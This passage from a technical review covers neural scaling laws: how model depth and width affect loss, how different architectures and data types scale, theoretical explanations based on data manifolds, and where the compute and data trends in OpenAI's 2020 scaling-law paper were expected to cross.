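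Two later papers stated the claim more broadly than OpenAI had, then argued against it. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) wrote that OpenAI had found networks of equal size to perform similarly "regardless of architectural details." In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) went further, writing that scaling laws treat architecture as interchangeable. They quoted Kaplan and colleagues as saying that the loss depends only on the total N and not on the shape, but the January paper contains no such sentence.

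The broad reading would greatly help someone defend the scaling hypothesis. If almost any network improves in the same way with size, progress requires only money and computers, and a forecaster need not predict inventions. But Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis requires only one design that scales, such as the Transformer. The narrow reading is enough for that version, because it implies that developers can enlarge the Transformer without first searching for a better shape.

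Some people who followed the field came to regard shape as a minor matter. When AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 in 2021, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *New GPT-3 competitor* called the model's improved balance of width and depth "trivial by comparison" with the fact that the public could use it.

### Is there a best depth for each size?

AI21 had taken that balance from *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), a study by Levine, Wies and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published five months after OpenAI's. They re-examined OpenAI's plot, in which networks with more than 6 layers followed a single trend, but among those with 6 or fewer, the deeper ones did better. They suspected that greater depth would also help beyond 6 layers once the networks were wide enough.

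Their theory measures how well a network can relate one half of a text to the other. If the network's output is a single product of something calculated from one half and something calculated from the other, it cannot take account of whether the two halves fit together. The separation rank is the smallest number of such products that add up to the network's output, so a network with a higher rank can represent more complicated dependencies between the halves.

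Levine and colleagues calculated this rank for a simplified Transformer without its normalization steps and some of its non-linear operations. Each layer combines three copies of its input, so the amount of mixing roughly triples with every layer. While the depth is below the base-3 logarithm of the width, the rank grows double-exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, so adding layers raises it much more than widening them does. Beyond that depth, the width limits the gain from extra layers. The logarithm of the rank then grows roughly as depth × width, and neither depth nor width has a clear advantage.

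They tested this on ordinary Transformers with 6 to 48 layers and between a million and 600 million parameters, using a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings small. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had lower loss once they were wide enough, as the theory predicted. At small sizes the deeper networks had higher loss, which the theory had not predicted.

In the experiments, the width that suited a given depth grew exponentially, as the theory implied, but at a very different rate. It doubled with every 12 or 13 additional layers, whereas in the simplified network the threshold width triples with every single layer. The practical recommendations therefore rest on the measurements. Levine and colleagues extended the fitted curve to the sizes of the GPT-3 models:

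| Parameters | OpenAI's shape (layers × width) | Recommended shape | Recommended aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 | 24 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 | 37 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 | 70 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 | 169 |
| 1 trillion | – | 95 × 30,100 | 317 |

On this account, most of the GPT-3 models were too shallow and the largest was too deep. The best aspect ratio rises with model size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised keeping it roughly constant. But the largest GPT-3 is almost 300 times the size of the largest network in the experiment, and the stated uncertainty of about 20% assumes that the curve keeps the same form up to that size.

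AI21 applied the advice to a full-scale model. In *Jurassic-1*, the white paper on that model, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues say they chose 76 layers with a width of 13,824. They used 76 instead of 80 because the layers and attention units had to divide evenly among processors. Sharir worked on both the theory and the model.

On ten tests without examples in the prompt, Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 had the same average score, 66.7%. Jurassic-1 predicted text better on 16 of 19 collections, but this is weak evidence about shape, because Jurassic-1 also had a vocabulary five times as large and different training data. The clearest benefit of the new shape was that it generated text up to 23% faster than GPT-3's on the same hardware, because more of the work could happen in parallel. Training steps were only 1.5% faster.

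The best shape also depends on the data. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues reported that an aspect ratio of about 10 was close to the best for images, video and mathematics, compared with about 100 for language. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the best ratio for images and mathematics at about 5. In a model of the standard design with 100 million parameters, a ratio of 100 means about 9 layers with a width of 940, and a ratio of 10 means about 44 layers with a width of 440.

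### Depth and width in newer studies

Researchers still disagree about how the best shape changes as networks grow. Fahim and Karim trained 30 Transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a 64-layer network had a higher loss (2.42 nats) than a 32-layer one (2.30 nats), although it also had 7% fewer parameters. They argue that in a deep, narrow network the training signal fades before it reaches the lowest layers, which then learn little.

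The gap of 0.12 nats is large, but the experiment doesn't show that depth caused it. Every shape used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited the shallow networks better, and Fahim and Karim ran each shape only once. At a width of 512, their 24-layer network did 0.03 nats worse than the 16-layer one, but the 32-layer network did almost as well as the 16-layer one. That 0.03 is within the noise, since Kaplan and colleagues had seen variations of 0.02 to 0.05 nats between runs that differed only in their random starting values. Fahim and Karim's fitted formula is also too uncertain to establish whether more parameters lower the loss at all. It implies that GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers, while Levine and colleagues recommended 80.

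*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. In the paper's fit, the preferred depth grows as N^0.46, so depth should grow faster than width. The table restates each study's result as advice for a developer who wants ten times as many parameters.

| Study | Largest network trained | Multiply depth by | Multiply width by |
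|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (constant ratio) | 1.5 billion | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Levine and colleagues (from 1.3 to 13 billion) | 600 million | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Fahim and Karim | 7 billion | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 50 million | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Levine and colleagues agree closely with Fahim and Karim about the rate of growth, though they recommend very different depths for GPT-3. Sun and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but it comes from tiny networks that read text byte by byte in 256-byte windows, and it may not hold at larger sizes.

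Sun and colleagues also tried to explain why some shapes do better. They measured how strongly each trained network's output responds to small changes in its input. At 10 million parameters and above, networks whose shapes gave lower loss responded less strongly, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at each size. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the two were almost unrelated. Sun and colleagues suggest that a good shape amplifies errors less, though a correlation among trained networks cannot show that this causes the lower loss.

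Many developers keep the ratio of width to depth fixed. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory cannot justify this as the best use of compute. The layers of a network can also differ in width. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compared several ways of varying the width at 500 million parameters, and the best networks were wide at the bottom and top of the stack and narrow in between. OpenAI could not have found this, because each network it tested had the same width in every layer.

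### Shape and performance after fine-tuning

All these comparisons measure loss during training or on similar text. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay and colleagues at Google asked whether shape matters more after fine-tuning. They used T5, a Transformer that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. They trained more than 200 versions, with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them on 17 language-understanding tasks.

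Before fine-tuning, the loss followed size and hardly depended on shape, as OpenAI had found. After fine-tuning, much of that pattern disappeared. Tay and colleagues recommend making a smaller model deeper before enlarging it in any other way, and three of their comparisons show the effect:

| Model | Parameters | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 79.2 |
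| Small, deepened to 24 layers | 193 million | 1.78 | 79.9 |
| Standard XL | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 84.4 |
| Large, deepened to 36 layers | 1.1 billion | 1.56 | 85.3 |
| Standard XXL | 11.3 billion | 1.43 | 85.2 |
| XL, deepened to 32 layers | 3.8 billion | 1.50 | 85.4 |

In each pair, the deeper model had fewer parameters and a higher loss, yet scored slightly better. A developer who chose by loss alone would have picked the larger model each time. Tay and colleagues accept that a very large model will still beat a very small one, but their point is about models of similar size, the ones developers usually compare.

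The standard T5 models have an unusual shape, which may exaggerate the effect. XXL's feed-forward part expands each token's list of numbers to 64 times its width, instead of the usual four, so its extra parameters may have been poorly placed. The benefit of adding layers also faded at around 32 to 36 layers, and deep networks are hard to spread over many machines.

Shape mattered less in earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, who recommended training large models and then compressing them. According to *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021), it made little difference even after fine-tuning on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A result from a single task is weaker evidence than an average over 17 tasks, but it suggests that the importance of shape varies between tasks and model families.

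### Do other architectures improve at the same rate?

The broad reading makes a prediction that researchers can test directly. If architecture does not matter, different designs should improve along similar curves as they grow. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. These are the losses for five of them, in nats per token:

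| Design | Tiny (16–26 million) | Base (210–248 million) | Large (0.7–1.0 billion) | XL (2.2–2.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated feed-forward layers | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolutions, which combine nearby tokens | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
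| Performer, with a cheaper form of attention | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The standard Transformer improved fastest overall as models grew, although other designs beat it at some sizes. The convolutional network nearly matched it at the smallest size but hardly improved between the two largest. Performer gained about half as much as the Transformer from Base to Large. ALBERT, which shares parameters between layers, got worse on the fine-tuned tasks as it grew.

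The researchers trained all ten designs with the same settings, which they had taken from work on the standard Transformer. Better settings might have helped some of the other designs, as they did when later researchers retuned OpenAI's small networks. But tuning alone probably doesn't explain such different curves.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with Transformers again, tuning the learning rate for each. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

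They then gave a Transformer the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of 2017. This older version needed more compute than the modern one, but the gap stayed about the same size as the networks grew. This supports applying the narrow reading to more than depth and width, because several years of improvements to the Transformer lowered its curve without making it noticeably steeper.

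Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and attribute a gain of about 350 times to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a further 3.7 times to the revised rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Their experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so the first figure could be far off. Several earlier studies had also found that changing the architecture barely changed the exponent.

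If scaling exponents differ between architectures, a test at one small size is a poor way to choose between them. Such a test would have understated the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and favoured the Evolved Transformer, which fell behind at larger sizes.

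## Do images, video and mathematics follow the same law?

The January paper dealt only with text. In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. The loss fell smoothly in every case, though they had to add a constant to the formula. They also found the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate for every kind of data. The result surprised them and their readers, and later measurements mostly disagree with it.

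### The experiments

A Transformer predicts tokens, so the researchers first had to turn everything into sequences of tokens.

- **Images:** They shrank about 100 million web photographs to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. Each pixel gives three tokens, one each for red, green and blue, so a 32×32 image is 3,072 tokens long. For 64×64 images, a separate network first compressed each picture into 256 or 1,024 codes.
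- **Video:** They used about 100 hours of web video, cut into clips of 16 frames and compressed to 4,096 tokens per clip.
- **Captioned pictures:** Some models predicted the picture from the caption, and others predicted the caption from the picture.
- **Mathematics:** A program generated unlimited problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other topics. The networks read them character by character, and only the answers counted towards the loss.

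The curves had the form

L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0 / x)^α

where x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute. The constant L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The second term is the reducible loss, and it is a pure power law. These are some of the fits for compute:

| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent of the loss | Exponent of the best model size |
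|---|---|---|---|
| Language (earlier results) | none fitted | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder test problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

In the third column, the exponent for language describes the whole loss, while the others describe only the part above the constant, which falls faster in proportion. The column therefore doesn't show that scale helps less with text than with images. Even with GPT-3's results, OpenAI could not yet estimate a constant for language. DeepMind's 2022 formula included one, 1.69 nats, and its exponent for model size was 0.34, higher than any that OpenAI found for images.

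Henighan and colleagues also measured the loss of every 32×32 model on each of a thousand test images. In nearly all cases, the loss on an individual image followed the same kind of curve as the average loss. As models grew, loss improved most on colourful scenes with people or crowds and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds.

### Entropy and distance from the truth

Suppose a model has to predict the flip of a fair coin. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when it gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. This is the coin's entropy, the uncertainty that remains however good the model is. A model that gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Cross-entropy loss is the sum of these two parts.

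Henighan and colleagues therefore read the irreducible loss as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model. They state that this assumes a Transformer with unlimited data, size and compute would match the true distribution exactly. If it could not, the irreducible loss would also include an error that scaling never removes, and the reducible loss would understate how far the model is from the true distribution.

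The mathematics results show that the constant in a fitted scaling law is not always an entropy. Each problem has one correct answer, so the true entropy is zero. But on problems harder than those in training, the fit for compute levels off at 0.14 nats per token and the fit for model size levels off at 0.28.

For images, the paper restates the fits per picture instead of per token. With compute C in petaflop-days, the reducible loss of a 32×32 image is (C / (2.7 × 10^26))^-0.1. At one petaflop-day this is (2.7 × 10^26)^0.1, or about 440 nats. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

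| Image size | Irreducible loss (nats per image) | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day | Reducible loss at 1,000 petaflop-days | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 602 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 38 times |
| 16×16 | 2,026 | 43 | 14 | 76 times |
| 32×32 | 6,806 | 440 | 220 | 1,024 times |

At 4.2 nats, the model gives a typical 8×8 image about 1/66 of its true probability. OpenAI called its billion-parameter models nearly perfect at this resolution. At 32×32, the figure is 440 nats, which means the model underestimates the probability by a factor of about 10^191. Reducing that figure to one nat would take about 7 × 10^22 times GPT-3's compute, so nobody will test that forecast.

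How close the 8×8 models came to perfect depends on the estimate of the entropy. Henighan and colleagues estimated it at 602 nats, and at 599 in a separate experiment that varied the amount of data. They took this close agreement, within half a percent, as a sign of consistency. But the difference of 3 nats is large compared with what the model had left to learn, which was 4.2 nats by the first estimate and about 7 by the second.

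The researchers used the captioned pictures to test whether a picture is worth a thousand words. They compared the loss on captions with and without the picture, and found that a 32×32 image supplied about 8 nats of information. Their best models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so the image supplied as much information as two or three words. When generating images from captions, a billion-parameter model used about 10% of the information in the caption. The fitted trend implies that a model would need three trillion parameters to use 20%.

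### Classifying images near the limit

Henighan and colleagues tested whether further scaling is still useful when a model's loss is close to the irreducible loss. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. They took the models that had learned to predict pixels, replaced the last layer with a simple classifier and fine-tuned the whole network. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the classification task from scratch.

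Pretraining networks to predict pixels made almost no difference to small ones but helped larger ones a great deal. Networks trained from scratch began to overfit as they grew, but the error rate of the pretrained ones kept falling along a power law well beyond 10 million parameters, where the curve for pixel prediction had visibly flattened. The paper concluded that much of what matters about an image may lie in the "last few bits" before the limit.

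The curve looks flat partly because it shows the total loss, most of which is irreducible. According to the paper's fit, going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers the total loss by about 3% but the reducible part by 38%, or almost 250 nats per image. The larger network had therefore learned much more about the images, which makes it less surprising that it classified them better. The result doesn't settle whether a lower loss improves performance in general, because it covers only one task, and the researchers had fine-tuned the models for it.

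### Harder mathematics problems

The mathematics program has a difficulty setting. OpenAI trained its networks on levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels 1 to 19, so the levels above 10 were harder than any in the training data. Larger networks did better on these harder levels too.

Henighan and colleagues then compared networks of different sizes at points in training where they had the same training loss. These networks performed almost equally well at each level of difficulty. Larger networks therefore did better on the hard problems only because they had learned the training problems better, not because their size helped them generalize. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found in January that a model's loss on books or Wikipedia depended on its loss on WebText2 and not otherwise on its size.

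Two features of the experiment complicate the results. Level 3 has only about a thousand different problems, while level 10 has ten billion, so the networks saw the easy ones many times and may have memorized them. The researchers also excluded two types of probability problem from the main trends because larger networks overfitted them and sometimes had a higher loss than smaller ones, though also a higher accuracy.

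### What the newsletter made of it

For each kind of data, Henighan and colleagues found the model size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The best size grew as C^0.64 to C^0.75, which they summarized as about C^0.7 for every kind of data, close to the January rule for text. They had expected the exponent to depend on the data, and said the near agreement surprised them more than the scaling laws themselves.

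Asya Bergal, who summarized the paper as a highlight for the *Alignment Newsletter*, was also struck by the common exponent. She thought it pointed to something more fundamental that she did not understand, and that a theory paper she had not yet read might explain it. To her, the ImageNet result seemed to support the view that AI systems will do much of their learning from unlabelled data.

She was much less sure what the results meant for powerful AI. She thought the most important open question was how loss translates into performance on tasks that people care about. She doubted that fine-tuned versions of these models, trained on the data then available, would have transformative effects even with 100,000 times more compute.

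People usually think that solving mathematics problems takes reasoning, yet the loss on them fell as smoothly as it did for pictures. From this, Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, drew the bolder conclusion that ability on reasoning tasks would also rise smoothly, and that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of ability. He rejected the alternative view that a network reasons only if it runs a procedure guaranteed to give the right answer, because people don't meet that standard either.

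Shah acknowledged that the models had not yet reached a level that anyone would call reasoning, and that the trend might still break there with a sudden jump in ability, though he would not bet on it. His inference also goes beyond the experiment because an average over many kinds of problem can improve smoothly even when progress on some of them is sudden, and the trend he relied on left out the two kinds on which the networks did worst.

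### Why should there be a power law at all?

Jared Kaplan, who worked on both of OpenAI's papers, had already proposed an explanation. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the common idea that a network reduces its input to the few features that matter for its task. These features trace out a surface, called the data manifold. Its dimension, d, is the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. The network divides this surface into small cells and makes a simple prediction within each. The exponent then follows in three steps:

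1. A network with N parameters can form about N cells. If each cell has sides of length s, then N is proportional to s^-d, so s shrinks as N^(-1/d).
2. If the network predicted a single value for each cell, its typical error would be proportional to s. Many networks can fit a slope within each cell, which makes the error proportional to s².
3. For small errors, the reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error. It therefore falls as s⁴, or N^(-4/d).

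The predicted exponent is 4/d. Halving the width of the cells cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many in four dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. The theory explains why exponents are small for complicated data and why a trend can stay smooth over such a wide range of sizes. It also suggests why different architectures might share an exponent, since the dimension would depend mainly on the data. Later researchers weakened this last point by finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

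Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data, which let them control the dimension, d. They used one network, the teacher, to compute a random function of 2 to 19 inputs and trained other networks to imitate it. They then estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained networks, and the estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. Results from a small image classifier also agreed with the formula.

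Language fit the theory less well. The January exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. The theory requires only that the exponent be at least 4/d, where d is the dimension, because a network may exploit simple structure in the data. Their measurement meets this condition, but so would any dimension above 53, and they admitted that an exact match would have been more exciting. Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20.

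The next year Kaplan and Sharma joined three Google researchers to extend the theory from model size to data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two cases. When either data or network size is scarce and the other is effectively unlimited, the loss is resolution-limited. The scarce resource determines how finely the network can divide the manifold, and the exponent depends on the data. When a small network gets more data, its loss approaches the best it can achieve, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited, because the gap comes from the random choice of training examples and averages out like any sampling error. The same happens when a network becomes very wide while its data stays fixed.

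Their experiments found the predicted exponent of 1 for variance-limited scaling across several datasets and architectures. The link between dimension and exponent was clear for artificial data but "less clear" for standard image collections. Merging the 100 categories of one image collection into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the structure of the images than on the task. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) later argued that the two kinds of scaling are not separate regimes. In any setting, the exponent for the bottleneck resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the other resource is universal.

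Shah reviewed both theory papers for the *Alignment Newsletter* and called the work a "solid attack" on the problem. He thought any theory of scaling must assume that reality is simple in some way. He considered a low-dimensional manifold a natural place to start, though it would not capture everything. He was cautious about the artificial data and found the more realistic tests less clean but still favourable.

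In one step of his explanation, Shah wrongly argued that the loss must be flat around each training example because training minimizes it there. A reader pointed out that training adjusts the parameters, not the inputs, so a network can be exactly right at an example and still have the wrong slope around it. Shah agreed and marked the argument as withdrawn. The mistake does not affect Sharma and Kaplan's derivation, which does not use that step.

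Safety researchers have since treated the question as open. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, describes the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood and lists at least three rival explanations, starting with the manifold theory. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds that it is unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

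Neither theory paper explains an exponent of 0.7 for the best model size. In the simplified linear models that Bahri and colleagues could solve, the loss falls at the same rate with parameters as with data. If this is also true of real networks, DeepMind's 2022 formula implies that the best size grows with compute to the power 0.5, whatever the dimension of the data.

### Did the common exponent survive?

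In 2022 DeepMind revised the January rule, lowering the exponent for text to about 0.5. Henighan and colleagues had used much the same training recipe as the January paper, including a warm-up of 3,000 steps for every network, so their exponents for other kinds of data were also open to doubt. Some of the agreement between kinds of data may have come from the shared recipe.

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the pixel experiment with separate training runs for each compute budget. For 32×32 images, they found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.55, compared with OpenAI's C^0.65. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's practice of reading the loss partway through long runs, but the long warm-up may be a likelier cause, given the later tests on text.

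The best exponent also varied with the goal and the image resolution. It was 0.56 for classifying images and 0.49 for completing a picture from its top half. For classification, Yan and colleagues' projections imply exponents of about 0.46 at 16×16 pixels and 0.66 at 64×64. They still accurately forecast the result of a run with five times more compute than any in the fit, predicting a classification accuracy of 46.39% and measuring 46.41%.

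Two studies measured several kinds of data with one method. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that vision needs more data relative to model size than language does. The exponents for vision and language differed by 0.10 in dense models and by 0.05 in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on text, images and sound in 268 experiments.

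| Study | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.75 | – |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.46–0.50 | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues (32×32 pixels) | – | 0.55 | – |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, dense | 0.47 | 0.37 | – |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, mixture-of-experts | 0.41 | 0.36 | – |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

All the figures are exponents for the best model size. Those for *Beyond Language Modeling* are one minus its exponents for data, assuming that the exponents for model size and data add up to one.

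The two 2026 studies disagree about images, and audio differs from both text and images, so Khandelwal and colleagues' equal values for text and images do not establish a universal exponent of 0.5. An earlier study of audio found 0.37, far below the new 0.62. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the type of network and the quality of the recordings may explain the difference. They also warn that their numbers probably depend on how they turned images and sound into tokens, and advise developers to fit the formula to their own setting. The formula still predicts well when fitted this way. On three training runs that they kept out of the fit, eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones.

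## Where was the trend expected to stop?

OpenAI could estimate where the loss would level off for images and video, but not for text, because the text curve was still straight. Kaplan and colleagues had made a rough guess for text in January 2020, which they inferred from a contradiction between two of their own laws.

### How the two laws collide

The contradiction takes three steps, with C for compute in petaflop-days:

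1. The January rule gives a developer with more compute only a little more text. According to the paper's summary of its fits, efficient training uses 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens and reads each of them once.
2. Limited text limits the loss. By the data law, a network that has D tokens to learn from cannot get below (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, even if it reads them many times.
3. Putting the first formula into the second gives the lowest loss that the text allows at each level of compute, which is 2.12 × C^-0.026.

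The compute law predicts a loss of 2.66 × C^-0.050. This loss starts above the limit but falls about twice as steeply, so it must eventually drop below it.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Text read (tokens) | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss the text allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

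In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, but the data law predicts that a model trained on that amount of text can't get below 1.49. At least one of the formulas has to fail before that point.

Kaplan and colleagues also described the problem in terms of overfitting. To limit overfitting, the amount of training text has to grow with compute (C) as C^0.54, but efficient training uses an amount that grows only as about C^0.26. Large enough models would therefore overfit without ever seeing the same passage twice, which makes little sense.

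"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its loss trends for compute and data would cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days, with a model of 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens of text and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. On a cautious reading, the laws would break down at that point or sooner.

### A guess at the entropy of text

The paper also made the bolder conjecture that a model at the crossing might have extracted "all of the reliable information available in natural language data". In that case no Transformer could do much better, and 1.7 nats would be roughly the entropy of text.

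The figure can be compared with older estimates. One nat is 1.44 bits, so 1.7 nats per token is 2.45 bits per token, or 0.57 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter and counted their guesses. He concluded that the entropy of printed English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader knows the preceding 100 letters.

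OpenAI's figure is just below that range, but the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Shannon used only the 26 letters and the space, while WebText2 has capitals, digits and punctuation. OpenAI's models could also use up to 1,024 tokens of context, or about 4,400 characters, and more context makes text easier to predict.

To explore how the curve might flatten, Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage. This would raise the loss by a constant amount that no model could remove, and the curve would bend as it approached that constant. The distance above the constant would then be a better measure of progress, and even a small reduction in it might mean a large improvement in quality. The added noise would shift all the trends equally, so the crossing would stay at the same compute. They therefore thought the crossing might be meaningful even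 if the loss had already begun to level off.

The conjecture has a logical weakness. The data law continues below 1.7 nats and gives 1.17 for ten trillion tokens. By itself, the crossing shows only that the model needs more text than the allocation rule provides. Reading it as the entropy of language requires assuming that more text would not improve the model.

### How far could the crossing move?

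The published numbers were, in the paper's words, "highly uncertain", by a factor of ten either way. Its own formulas allow a much wider range. The paper gives two versions of the formula for text use, and its joint formula for size and data implies a second version of the data law, with an exponent of 0.103 instead of 0.095. The paper calls the differences between the two sets of fitted values very slight. Combining them gives four crossings:

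| Exponent of the data law | Text used by efficient training (tokens) | Crossing (petaflop-days) | Loss there (nats per token) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.095 | 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.103 | 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.103 | 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | 3.3 × 10^6 | 1.26 | 0.42 |

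The highest crossing is about 300 times the lowest. The first row matches the published compute, loss and model size, but at that point the model would have read only 250 billion tokens, not the published 1 trillion. The constant in the second row gives a figure closer to the published amount of text. Calculating the constant directly from the recommended model sizes gives 2.2 × 10^10, which supports the constant in the first row.

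The crossing moves so easily because the two lines are nearly parallel. Their exponents differ by only 0.024, so raising or lowering either line by 1% moves the crossing by a factor of 1.5, and a 5% shift moves it by a factor of seven. A fit can therefore predict the loss very accurately and still be nearly useless for locating the crossing.

The data law was also the less secure of the two, because it came from a single network of about 700 million parameters. The paper's law for parameters predicts that the loss of a network that size levels off at 2.44 nats, even with unlimited text. Above about 4.5 billion tokens, the data law predicts losses below 2.44 nats, which the tested network could not have reached. OpenAI extended the law to more than 50 times that much text to locate the crossing. The joint formula came from networks of many sizes, which is a reason to prefer its version of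 the data law and therefore the later crossings it gives.

### GPT-3 and the October explanation

Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as still "many orders of magnitude away", but it was less than three orders of magnitude beyond their largest runs. Four months later, GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it in compute. If the entropy of text had been 1.7 nats, GPT-3, with a loss of about 1.73, would have had almost nothing left to learn. The two figures come from different mixtures of text, so the comparison is loose, but the trend through GPT-3 showed no obvious bend.

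In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues returned to the problem, using models of small images. They plotted each model's loss against the number of tokens it had trained on so far, alongside the data law, which gives the loss a network reaches if it trains on that many tokens until it stops improving. The learning curves lay above the data law because one pass through the data does not extract everything a network could learn from it, but larger models' curves were closer to it.

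This suggested that the compute law was steep only because training had started out inefficient, which would resolve the contradiction. A larger model learns more from each token on the first pass, and this had let the loss fall quickly with compute even though the data grew slowly. But no model can learn more from a token than the token contains. Near the crossing, the learning curves would merge with the data law, a second pass would bring no benefit, and the loss would then fall only at the slower rate the data law allows.

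OpenAI drew the same chart for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. It had to reuse the data law from January 2020, which came from models trained on somewhat different text with a context window half as long. It allowed for a 2% error, which is enough to move the crossing point by a factor of more than two. For images, changing the exponent for optimal model size by only 5% also moved the projection a long way.

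Henighan and colleagues called the explanation a plausible hypothesis and did not test it. They noted that, as a consequence, the best balance between model size and data might eventually change to follow the trends for overfitting. In the January paper, the amount of text must grow as N^0.74 to avoid overfitting. Since C ≈ 6ND, the best model size would then grow as C^0.57 and the text as C^0.43. This is much closer to the equal growth DeepMind found in 2022 than to OpenAI's rule.

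### Would text run out first?

On LessWrong, nostalgebraist explained the October hypothesis at much greater length than OpenAI had. He compared the training text to a quarry and the model to the machine that mines it. Building a better machine helps while the current one is wasteful, but once the machine recovers nearly everything on the first pass, only a bigger quarry will yield more.

He also worked out why the January rule must fail at that stage. Under that rule, developers stop training when the loss is about 10% above the level the network would finally reach. A sufficiently efficient network is already closer than that after one pass through the text, so developers can no longer stop early and use the saved compute for a larger model.

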